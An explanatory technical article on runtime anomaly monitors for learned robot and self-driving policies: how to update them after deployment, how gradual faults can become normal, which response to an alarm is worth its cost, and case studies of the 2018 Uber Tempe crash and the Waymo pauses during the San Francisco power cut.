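| Difference from normal data | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Disagreement among plans | No alarm | Alarm if the plans scatter | No alarm |
| Labelled outcomes | No alarm | Alarm if the labelled failures include similar slips | No alarm |
| Progress | No alarm | Alarm, but perhaps after the mug has fallen | No alarm |
| Stated limits | No alarm | Alarm when the predicted tilt passes 20 degrees | No alarm |
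| Correct response | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

With the empty mug, all four kinds of evidence correct the false alarm. The sampled plans consistently use a rim grasp, the policy's features don't resemble those of earlier failures, the mug is moving towards the sink on schedule, and the predicted tilt is 8 degrees. The evidence from labelled outcomes deserves the least weight here because detectors that rely on it do worst on new skills, such as this rim grasp.

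The monitors differ in how quickly they would react to the slipping mug. If the predictor has a good model of how wet mugs move, the tilt limit gives the earliest warning. A detector trained on labelled failures may also react in time if it has learnt from other slippery objects. The policy's plans might scatter as the mug turns, or the policy might carry on with the same plan, in which case FIPER would give no alarm. A VLM that takes 14 seconds to answer would probably respond only after the mug had broken.

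In the last column, the robot delivers the tea on time, upright and with a gentle grip, but keeps a finger in the customer's drink all the way from the counter. The policy's plans agree with one another, people labelled earlier deliveries as successes whenever the tea arrived, and no limit covers the inside of a mug. The only alarm comes from the monitor that measures difference from normal data, which would have raised the same alarm for the empty mug.

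## Updating the monitor after the system has learned

After a week, the café robot may have picked up several hundred mugs by the rim. The grasp is now routine, but a frozen monitor, which nobody changes after deployment, still raises an alarm every time. Engineers could stop these false alarms by adding all of the week's runs to the normal data and retraining the monitor. But the monitor would also stop raising an alarm when the robot puts a finger in the tea, and no other alarm sounded when that happened.

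Engineers have four options, which differ in how much of the monitor they change:

| Option | What changes | What engineers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the monitor frozen | Nothing | Nothing | Each new skill keeps setting off alarms |
| Move the threshold | One number | A record of which alarms were false | The order of the scores stays the same |
| Refit part of the model | Usually the last layer | The outcomes of recent episodes | The monitor can use only the features it already computes |
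| Retrain the model | Every weight | Many suitable recordings | The monitor may lose what it learnt earlier |

Retraining also takes time. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending a monitor's decisions when operating conditions change, retraining it on data from the new normal conditions and then resuming. This suits a machine that can safely run without a monitor for a while. A delivery robot would have no monitor while its new skill was least tested, and someone would still have to establish that the new conditions were normal.

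### When a new threshold is enough

Moving the threshold is the cheapest update, and it works if a change shifts every score by about the same amount. Suppose the café robot makes two successful and two failed runs in each of these situations:

| Situation | Peak scores, successful runs | Peak scores, failed runs | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 and 3 | 6 and 7 | 5 |
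| After a change that adds 4 to every score | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 | 9 |
| After a change that reorders the scores | 6 and 9 | 5 and 8 | None |

In the last row, a threshold low enough to catch both failures (below 5) also flags both successes. A threshold high enough to pass both successes (at least 9) misses both failures. Moving the threshold changes how many runs raise an alarm but not how the runs rank by score, so the AUROC stays the same.

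An operator could easily overlook this problem, because a new threshold can bring the false alarm rate back to its target even if the monitor now misses most failures.

### Learning from likely false alarms

Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, made an early attempt to retrain a driving monitor on data from the road. They started with an autoencoder from SelfOracle, the monitor that rebuilds camera images, and divided the inputs that might confuse it into three kinds:

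- **Underrepresented inputs** appear in the training data, but too rarely for the monitor to learn them well. A single sharp bend on a mostly straight track might be one.
- **Novel inputs** are missing from the training data although the car ought to handle them, such as light rain.
- **Invalid inputs** lie outside the conditions for which engineers designed the car, so the monitor should keep rejecting them.

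Retraining should add underrepresented and novel inputs to the normal data and leave invalid ones out. The autoencoder may rebuild all of them badly, so its error alone cannot sort them. Stocco and Tonella therefore also measured how uncertain the steering network was. They ran the network repeatedly on the same image, switching off a different random part each time, and calculated how much the steering angles varied. They then combined the two measurements:

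| | Low steering uncertainty | High steering uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **High rebuilding error** | Likely false alarm, so use it for retraining | Likely correct alarm |
| **Low rebuilding error** | Likely correct silence | Likely miss |

They tested the rule in a driving simulator with rain between a hundredth and a tenth as heavy as in the SelfOracle experiments. The original autoencoder raised 143 false alarms, and the rule identified 134 of them. Retraining reduced the number of false alarms to 13. In dry conditions, where the false alarms came from underrepresented images, retraining reduced them from 65 to one.

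The researchers also tried replacing uncertainty with the car's distance from the centre of its lane, treating anything under 1.5 metres as good driving. This identified only 65 of the 143 false alarms but needed much less computation. Measuring uncertainty took so much computing power that the car drove noticeably worse above 15 miles per hour.

The fall from 143 to 13 is large, but the test was easy because it used the same track and the same kind of rain that the monitor had just learnt. The test also included only two failures to check whether the retrained monitor could still detect danger. It caught both, as the original had, but a monitor that missed half of all failures would still catch both a quarter of the time.

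Stocco and Tonella warn that the rule could make a monitor less sensitive to real danger. Suppose a car drives through standing water on a bend and happens not to skid. The steering network gives nearly the same angle every time, so the rule classifies the alarm as false and adds the images to the normal data. After retraining, the monitor no longer raises an alarm at standing water, even for a car that arrives faster and may skid.

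FIPER has a similar weakness, since agreement among the policy's plans can block a correct alarm. But each such mistake blocks only one alarm, whereas a mistake in the retraining data affects every later alarm of the same kind. Stocco and Tonella did not observe this in their experiment, but with only two failures they had little chance to.

Their method also enlarged the training set with every false alarm by adding copies of the images the monitor had misjudged. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) instead weights images by their rebuilding error. This requires no additional training data and reduces the risk that the monitor will forget older conditions. The new method still relies on measures of the car's driving to decide which alarms were false.

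### Refitting the last layer after every episode

A more direct way to find out whether an alarm was false is to wait and see how the episode ends. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built a monitor for VLA models, SFF, that learns from the outcome of every episode. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers train a small neural network to predict failure from the VLA model's internal features. They then fix every layer except the last.
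2. Each time the policy plans its next movements, the fixed layers produce 128 numbers. SFF adds the share of the time limit that has passed and a constant, making a list z of 130 numbers.
3. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, θ·z, is the score.
4. SFF raises an alarm if the highest score so far in the episode exceeds the threshold.
5. After the episode, SFF receives the outcome and recalculates the weights θ. If the episode succeeded, it also adjusts the threshold.

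To recalculate the weights after episode e, SFF finds the θ that minimises:

Σₖ ρᵉ⁻ᵏ · (average of (yₖ − θ·z)² over episode k) + a‖θ − θ₀‖² + δ‖θ‖²

yₖ is 1 if episode k failed and 0 if it succeeded, so the first part raises scores in failed episodes and lowers them in successful ones. With ρ = 0.999, an episode's influence halves after about 690 more episodes. The second part pulls the weights towards θ₀, the weights engineers set before deployment, with strength a. The last part, with a very small δ, discourages large weights.

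A simplified case with a single feature shows how the pull works. Suppose the feature equals 1 throughout some runs and 0 throughout the rest, and its original weight is θ₀ = 0.2. If n runs with the feature include f failures, then, leaving out ρ and δ, the new weight is:

θ = (f + aθ₀) / (n + a)

With a = 10, six failures in ten runs raise the weight from 0.2 to 0.4. After 24 failures in 40 runs it reaches 0.52, and it approaches 0.6 if runs keep failing at the same rate. A few unlucky runs therefore cannot override what the monitor learnt before deployment.

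The threshold τ has its own rule, which applies only after successful episodes:

τ ← τ + η(m − α)

Here m is 1 if SFF raised an alarm during the episode and 0 otherwise, α is the target false alarm rate, and η sets the step size. With the researchers' settings, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These steps cancel out when false alarms occur at the target rate, as they do for the allowance in Lin and colleagues' monitor.

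If SFF also adjusted the threshold after failures, correct alarms would raise it too. When Jadhav and colleagues tried this in simulation, the share of successful episodes with an alarm fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the share of failures flagged by the end of the episode fell from 94% to 29%.

After N successful episodes, the rule guarantees that the false alarm rate is within 21/N of the target, however the scores change. After 1,000 successes, this margin is about two percentage points. Like the guarantee for that allowance, this one covers only the long-run average, and it does not limit missed failures.

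### Tests in simulation and on recorded robot runs

In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues used SmolVLA, a small VLA model, on tasks from a standard robot benchmark. They dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera or imitated wear, without telling the monitor. They then compared SFF with the same monitor kept frozen and with a score that measures only distance from successful runs. These are the AUROCs after each new condition had lasted for 20 episodes:

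| Test | Frozen monitor | SFF | Distance from successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| Ten tasks in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Nine tasks with a published set of changes | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| Nine tasks from new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| The same nine tasks with another version of SmolVLA | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

SFF improved on the frozen monitor in four of the five tests, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. On the kitchen tasks, the plain distance score did better than both SFF and the frozen monitor, even though it used no outcomes from after deployment. Unfamiliarity predicted failure well there, probably partly because the researchers chose changes strong enough to make the policy fail more often.

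The simulation also included one harmless change, new wall colours, which left the success rate close to normal. The researchers excluded it from these comparisons, so the results mostly concern changes that hurt the policy and provide less evidence about harmless novelty.

Larger updates did no better. In every experiment, resetting the monitor whenever a statistical test detected drift gave a lower AUROC than leaving it frozen. On the two sets of tasks where the researchers ran every method, retraining on all the labelled episodes gave AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.672, compared with 0.705 and 0.719 for the frozen monitor.

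The real-robot evidence comes from 434 recorded runs of four VLA models on SO-101 robot arms. Jadhav and colleagues fitted each monitor to ten runs of one task and used five more to set its threshold. They then played back the remaining runs of that task, followed without warning by runs of another task or by another version of the policy. The AUROCs were:

| VLA model | Frozen, before the switch | SFF, before the switch | Frozen, after the switch | SFF, after the switch |
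|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.549 | 0.492 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.637 | 0.552 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.581 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.536 | 0.656 |

After the switch, the frozen monitor's average was close to chance, while SFF's was 0.656. Even with SFF, a successful run scored higher than a failed one in about a third of comparisons.

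The gain also took time. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor scored 0.51. A fleet that changes its policy every few episodes might never get this benefit, unless many robots running the same version pool their outcomes.

Before the switch, the updated monitor did worse than the frozen one, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.62. The frozen monitor already suited the task, and the few new outcomes mostly added noise. An operator who expects few changes may therefore do better with a frozen monitor.

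With π0, the frozen monitor scored 0.582 before the switch and 0.581 after it, so the switch did no measurable damage. SFF's gain came from improving a monitor that had been weak from the start, rather than from restoring performance lost in the switch.

A larger problem is that the task and the policy usually changed together in the recordings, so their effects cannot be separated. Because each task had its own trained copy of the VLA model, 38 of the 40 switches changed both the task and the policy weights. The other two changed only the policy version. After a switch, a frozen monitor that reads internal features may fail because the task is new, or because the new copy represents the same scene with different numbers. The monitor might fail less often if the robot started a new task with the same policy.

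An operator would usually know when such a switch happened and could fit a new monitor. Jadhav and colleagues tested this too, restarting one monitor exactly at the switch. It averaged 0.613 afterwards, so SFF's advantage over this more realistic alternative was 0.044 instead of 0.121. The result also depended on how strongly the weights were pulled towards their original values. With this strength set to a = 100, which had worked best on some of the simulated tasks, the average gain over the frozen monitor fell to 0.043, and π0.5 showed no gain.

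Nobody has yet reported a live trial of SFF. In the recordings, alarms had no effect on the robot, so every run continued to its end. The five runs used to set each threshold were too few for a 10% false alarm rate, so there is no false alarm figure from a real robot.

In use, people may record outcomes late, wrongly or not at all. On the recorded runs, reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered SFF's AUROC by 0.036, and removing half of them lowered it by 0.060. Alarms can also remove outcomes, because if every alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. The only successes left are runs without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold, so the robot would stop more and more often. Jadhav and colleagues found that stopped runs had little effect on the weights, but in that test the threshold was still updated with every outcome.

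### Searching for failures the monitor misses

SFF has to wait for a robot to fail before it can learn from the failure. In EvoEye, Cheng and colleagues instead look for informative failures in a driving simulator. Their monitor predicts whether a collision will happen within three seconds. They first train it on six hours of random traffic scenarios, then repeat these steps for another six hours:

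1. Pick an earlier scenario and measure how wrong the monitor was on it and on similar ones.
2. If the errors were large or varied a lot, create a new scenario nearby, for example by changing a car's speed slightly. Otherwise, usually choose one at random from the full range.
3. Run the scenario and compare the monitor's predictions with what happened.
4. After every 20 new scenarios, update the monitor on all the data so far and recalculate its errors.

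The search looks for the monitor's mistakes, including false alarms, and these may differ from the driving software's mistakes. A crash that the monitor predicts well adds little to its training, while a safe overtaking manoeuvre that it mistakes for an impending crash may add a lot.

Cheng and colleagues compared this search with random scenarios and with a search for crashes, giving each the same six hours. The table shows the share of dangerous frames that each monitor caught, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5% per frame:

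| Monitor | All dangerous frames, motorway | All dangerous frames, junction | Previously missed frames, motorway | Previously missed frames, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 49% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| After random scenarios | 43% | 70% | 14% | 39% |
| After a search for crashes | 40% | 66% | 13% | 30% |
| After a search for the monitor's errors | 56% | 75% | 31% | 48% |

The original monitor scores zero in the last two columns by definition, so those columns are useful only for comparing the three updated versions. The search for errors did best in every column. On the motorway, six more hours of either random scenarios or crashes made the monitor slightly worse, so the choice of data mattered more than the amount.

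The researchers also gave the extra data to an autoencoder that learnt only from frames without collisions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the motorway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the junction. Such small changes are to be expected if the missing information is about danger, because the autoencoder cannot learn from the crashes that the search finds.

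Engineers could repeat the search on each new software version before it reaches the road. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, since the driving software stayed the same throughout. Their search also varies only the settings its designers choose, which were 20 on the motorway, such as speed and braking, and ten at the junction. It would not have produced the flooded road that the Waymo car drove into.

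### How faults become part of normal

*Continuous Online Fault Detection for Mobile Robots via Adaptive Edge Models* (Levy, Verstaevel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a monitor that is updated during use. According to Jadhav and colleagues, this monitor is a small fault detector distilled from a larger model. It adapts by recursive least squares, which revises the weights in a weighted sum after each new observation, and this restores its performance after mechanical wear that was absent from its training data. The update is useful if the wear is harmless and the operator wants to detect other faults, but it can hide wear that is itself dangerous.

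Suppose a delivery robot's brakes wear out slowly, so its stopping distance grows by 1% a week, and the monitor raises an alarm when the distance is more than 10% above normal. A monitor that is never updated raises its first alarm in week 10. If engineers instead refit the monitor every week to the previous week's trips, it compares each stop with stops that were only 1% shorter and never raises an alarm, even after a year, when the robot needs 68% more distance to stop.

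The risk that an update will hide a fault can depend on the direction of the change. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) studies motors whose usual temperature had shifted, always downwards. The researchers also simulated upward shifts, because the two directions affect fault detection differently. If a motor starts to run cooler, a fixed temperature limit gives a late warning of overheating, and lowering the limit helps. If it starts to run hotter, the fixed limit causes false alarms. Raising the limit stops them, but a rising temperature is also the sign of the fault the monitor is meant to detect.

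Even a frozen monitor can miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) simulated four walking or hopping robots and added a steadily growing error to their velocity readings. A world model predicted each robot's next readings, and its prediction error served as the anomaly score. The monitor nearly always raised an alarm within the next 700 steps if the added error grew faster than a certain rate, but almost never did if it grew more slowly. Using a larger world model barely changed that rate.

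Hong also found that no detector responded to an error that swung back and forth around zero, and describes this as a fundamental limit. However, at the same setting, the steady error grew to 700 times the maximum size of the swinging one by the end of the run, so the swinging error may have gone undetected partly because it was smaller.

In the same experiments, a one-legged robot often fell before the detector raised an alarm. At one setting, it fell an average of 25 steps after the error began, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. The robot fell in about half of its runs even with almost no added error. Still, a monitor that averages its scores over time to avoid false alarms may react too late for a machine that fails quickly.

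A monitor can learn to treat repeated near misses as normal, much as it can with wear. Suppose a delivery robot often passes just behind reversing lorries and has never been hit. People record every trip as a success because the meals arrive. If a monitor like SFF raises an alarm on ten of these trips in a row, its threshold rises by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the weights also lowers its scores for scenes with reversing lorries. The labels are all correct, but the monitor is now less likely to raise an alarm before a lorry hits the robot.

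A better record would include how close each episode came to harm, as well as whether it succeeded. Repeating a trip with a 20-centimetre gap does not make the gap any larger, and a written limit on that gap stays the same when the monitor learns.

### Safeguards for updates

A fixed reference is the most direct protection against gradual change. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) trained a world model on camera images from a robot arm working normally, then froze the model. When the arm's base joint was shifted by 10 degrees in a way that its joint sensors could not register, the frozen model used the wrist camera to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting for this reduced the arm's median error in reaching a target from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres.

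If the researchers had kept retraining the model on images from the shifted arm, it might have learned to treat the shift as normal. Even the frozen model needed some normal movements from each session as a zero point, so somebody had to know that those movements were normal.

A company can apply the same idea by running a frozen copy of the original monitor alongside the updated one, without letting the copy interrupt the robot. Suppose the updated monitor keeps flagging 1% of trips while the frozen copy's rate rises from 1% to 8%. The robots may have learnt to use car parks, or their brakes may be wearing out. Engineers can't tell which from the rates alone, but they can tell that the updated monitor has come to treat a change as normal and that somebody should look at the trips the frozen copy flagged.

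Engineers can also keep a fixed set of recordings that they never use for training. It should include past failures and near misses as well as ordinary runs. Before replacing the monitor, they run the old and new versions on this set and reject the new one if it misses failures that the old one caught. Stocco and Tonella recommend this kind of regression testing, along with keeping an archive of older data to mix into each retraining.

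The set needs enough failures to give a useful estimate of how many the monitor misses. If a new monitor catches all of 29 independent failures, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of failures like them. If it catches both failures in a set of two, the number in Stocco and Tonella's experiment, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 78%. The recordings also become outdated as the policy changes, so engineers need to add new failures while keeping the old ones.

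People can review new data before the monitor learns from it. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a monitor that updates its model of normal behaviour with new data only after an operator has labelled the data normal. Operators can also report anomalies that the monitor missed. If the reviewer recognised the danger, this review would stop the monitor from learning to treat a drive through standing water as normal just because it ended safely.

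Reviewing random trips is a practical way to find common problems, but not rare ones. If one car-park trip in 1,000 is unsafe, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 random trips to have a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewer's time is better spent on trips where the frozen and updated monitors give different results, or where the robot came close to a written limit. A small random sample is still useful, because both monitors may miss the same problem.

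To be able to restore an earlier monitor when a bad update gets through, the company needs to save the model, its threshold and the version of the policy it was monitoring. SFF's entire state takes up only about one megabyte. But SFF combines all past outcomes into running totals and does not store the episodes. If engineers discover in June that somebody mislabelled a batch of near misses in March, they have to restore the copy from before the mistake and feed in the later outcomes again, which they can do only if they kept a separate log.

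Restoring an old monitor can also bring back the original problem. If the robots have learnt to use car parks since March, the March monitor will flag those trips again. The company could restore the March policy too, to match the monitor, but the robots would lose everything they had learnt since.

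## Deciding what the machine does when the alarm sounds

Whichever version of the monitor a company runs, an alarm prevents harm only if the machine or a person acts on it. The table lists the usual responses, from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | Warning time it needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | None, because it can't prevent the harm on this trip | Some of a reviewer's time |
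| Slow down | A second or more to lose speed | A short delay, and on a busy road the risk of a collision from behind |
| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes for an answer, plus the time to act on it | The person's attention, and a blocked path if the machine waits |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The time that controller needs to reach a safe state | A slower or abandoned task |
| Stop | The braking time | A lost task, and danger if the stopped machine is in the way |

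Asking a remote operator for help is a milder response than braking, but it can need more warning. A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in one second and one metre. If an operator takes 15 seconds to look at the video and answer, the robot can travel 30 metres, so in practice it has to slow down or pause while it waits. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. The three or four seconds of warning that EvoEye typically gave in simulation would be enough for the car to lose most of that speed, but not enough to consult anyone.

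*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching something. It also warns that human intervention gives little protection if the operator lacks the time, information or authority to act.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a machine has two controllers. The first is the learned policy, which normally operates the machine. The second is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it takes over when the policy gets too close to breaking a safety limit.

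The switching rule uses the set R of all states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine within its limits. The policy stays in control only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is in R.

Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a wall at a steady 2 metres per second. The software checks its state every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The robot may cover 0.6 metres before it starts to slow and then needs another metre to stop. The policy can therefore keep control at 1.7 metres from the wall, but at 1.5 metres the trusted controller has to brake.

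Like other checks against a stated limit, this rule does not depend on whether the policy's behaviour is new, and it covers only harms that engineers have described. An anomaly monitor can still help when the calculation uses a false assumption. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2.6 metres instead of 1.6. A monitor that detects unusual wheel slip could trigger the switch earlier.

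*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 design in which a monitor chooses between a learned model and a safe fallback. Its designers argued that only the fallback would need certification, but they left the design of the monitor for later. That is a large omission, because a verified fallback is useless if the monitor switches to it too late.

The fallback may also fail for the same reason as the policy. If a blurred camera misleads the policy, it will also mislead a trusted controller that uses the same camera. Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the robot stops, it may drive straight at the wall again, so they might first require a larger margin or a person's approval.

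### When an intervention is worth its cost

A company should intervene when:

p · H > C

A response is justified when p is at least C/H, where p is the probability that harm will follow without intervention, H is the harm that the intervention would avoid in that case, and C is the expected loss from intervening. If several responses are possible, the best is the one with the largest pH − C.

The share of alarms that are real can serve as an estimate of p. In the earlier fleet example, it fell from 8.7% to 1.1% after the robots learnt a new skill. Suppose the same happens in a warehouse where an average collision costs £5,000, including injuries. Stopping prevents 80% of collisions and slowing down prevents 60%, so H is £4,000 or £3,000. Slowing down costs £1 in lost time. A stop costs £4 in a quiet aisle and £60 in a busy one, where other robots queue behind. The average gain per alarm is:

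| Share of alarms that are real | Slow down | Stop in a quiet aisle | Stop in a busy aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | £260 | £344 | £288 |
| 1.1% | £32 | £40 | −£16 |

Before the robot has the new skill, stopping is the best response in both aisles. Afterwards, stopping is still best in the quiet aisle, but slowing the robot down is better in the busy one.

On a motorway, the main cost of stopping is the danger from traffic behind. Suppose that pulling over to the hard shoulder prevents 70% of the crashes that would follow an alarm, but causes a new crash once in 500 attempts. Stopping in the lane prevents 90% but causes a new crash once in 50. If all the crashes are equally serious, the expected numbers per 1,000 alarms are:

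| Chance that a crash follows if the car carries on | Carry on | Pull over | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 1.1% | 11 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| 20% | 200 | 62 | 40 |

At 1.1%, stopping in the lane would nearly double the number of crashes, while pulling over would halve it. Stopping in the lane becomes the best choice only above 9%. If the danger is three seconds away, though, the car has no time to reach the hard shoulder and must either brake in the lane or carry on. Braking is the better of the two above about 2.2%.

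All these figures are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate in practice because a fleet that has just learnt a skill has few past alarms to estimate it from. A rough estimate may still be enough, since pulling over is the best of the three choices whenever p is between about 0.3% and 9%.

Avoiding one motorway hazard can also lead a car into another. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into closed construction lanes. According to the recall notice, the cars may have either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that cars continued to enter work zones and that California barred Waymo from its motorways from 11 November 2026.

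### Whether alarms made a robot arm safer

Haider and colleagues tested whether monitors raise the alarm early enough for a response to work. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target. In familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box dangerously, which they defined as a fall to the floor or more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

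They then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. With a box 20 times heavier than usual, the arm completed the task in 82 episodes, but there were dangerous drops in 30. At least 12 successful episodes must therefore have included a dangerous drop, which a label of "success" would not record.

The study compared three detectors, all fitted to normal episodes. One measured the distance to the nearest familiar state, and another predicted several steps ahead from past states. The third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three were good at telling changed conditions from normal ones, with average AUROCs of about 0.9.

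To find out which drops were preventable, the researchers replayed each episode and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as in time only if it came before the last moment at which freezing worked. The results for PEDM, which caught the largest share on average, were:

| Change | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed (steps) | Drops flagged in time | Drop-free episodes flagged |
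|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 13 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 19 | 43% | 56% |
| Ball instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 10 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 29% | 100% |

At these rates, PEDM flagged about 122 of the 198 drops in time and about 227 of the 302 episodes without a drop. If each timely alarm had frozen the arm and prevented the drop, the detector would have been worth using if a drop was more than about twice as bad as a needless stop.

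A much cruder method might have done almost as well. Freezing the arm at the start of a randomly chosen 75% of episodes would have stopped about as many drop-free episodes as PEDM did and, if freezing early works as well as freezing at the last moment, prevented about 113 drops. Under these changed conditions, PEDM was therefore little better than chance at choosing which episodes to stop.

The experiment does not show whether detection improved safety overall, because Haider and colleagues never ran a detector and the freezing response together. They conclude that such detectors are sensitive to unfamiliar situations but cannot accurately separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones. The detectors could still be useful for slowing the arm or calling somebody over, since both disrupt the work less than abandoning the task.

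### Tempe and the second without braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's hazard detection was part of its driving software, not a learned anomaly monitor, but the case shows what can happen when engineers suppress a response to avoid false alarms.

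| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
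| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

Uber built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very sudden increase in braking. It gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered nearly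 19 metres during it.

The system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed after the delay, but only if this could prevent the collision completely. Braking that hard couldn't prevent it, so the system planned only a gradual slowdown, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact speed.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The system could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so it would have taken up to 1.4 seconds to reach full force. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been 20–25 mph.

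A mild response to the earlier uncertainty might have helped more. The classification had already changed twice by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later than it did, at about 23 mph. The woman might have been out of its path by then.

Volvo, which made the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system turned on. The system would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, because braking delayed the car slightly and gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed in the simulations that the sensors worked perfectly. In the real car, Volvo's system was off whenever Uber's was driving, partly because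 their radars could interfere with each other.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking.

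The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's design relied on the operator to respond in an emergency but did not ensure that the operator was watching.

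Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph.

### San Francisco and the cars that waited

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused a different problem by pausing. They were following a protocol for confirming what to do at dark traffic signals, and Waymo does not describe this protocol as a learned anomaly monitor. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the state regulator that a car requesting confirmation waits for a remote assistant to answer, so that it doesn't enter the junction inappropriately.

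The answer usually comes quickly, but a queue forms if requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If 12 requests arrive each minute, there is little delay. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly towards the end, because a car already waiting doesn't send a new request.

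Waymo's filing says that the first signals went dark at about noon but that requests didn't far exceed their usual number until about 5 pm. The company suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fitted the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it.

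Waymo notes that the 1,593 stops include those caused by congestion, other drivers and routine traffic, so they are not a count of unnecessary pauses at dark signals. If a car drove on safely after a person checked the junction, that does not show it would have been safe to go without the check.

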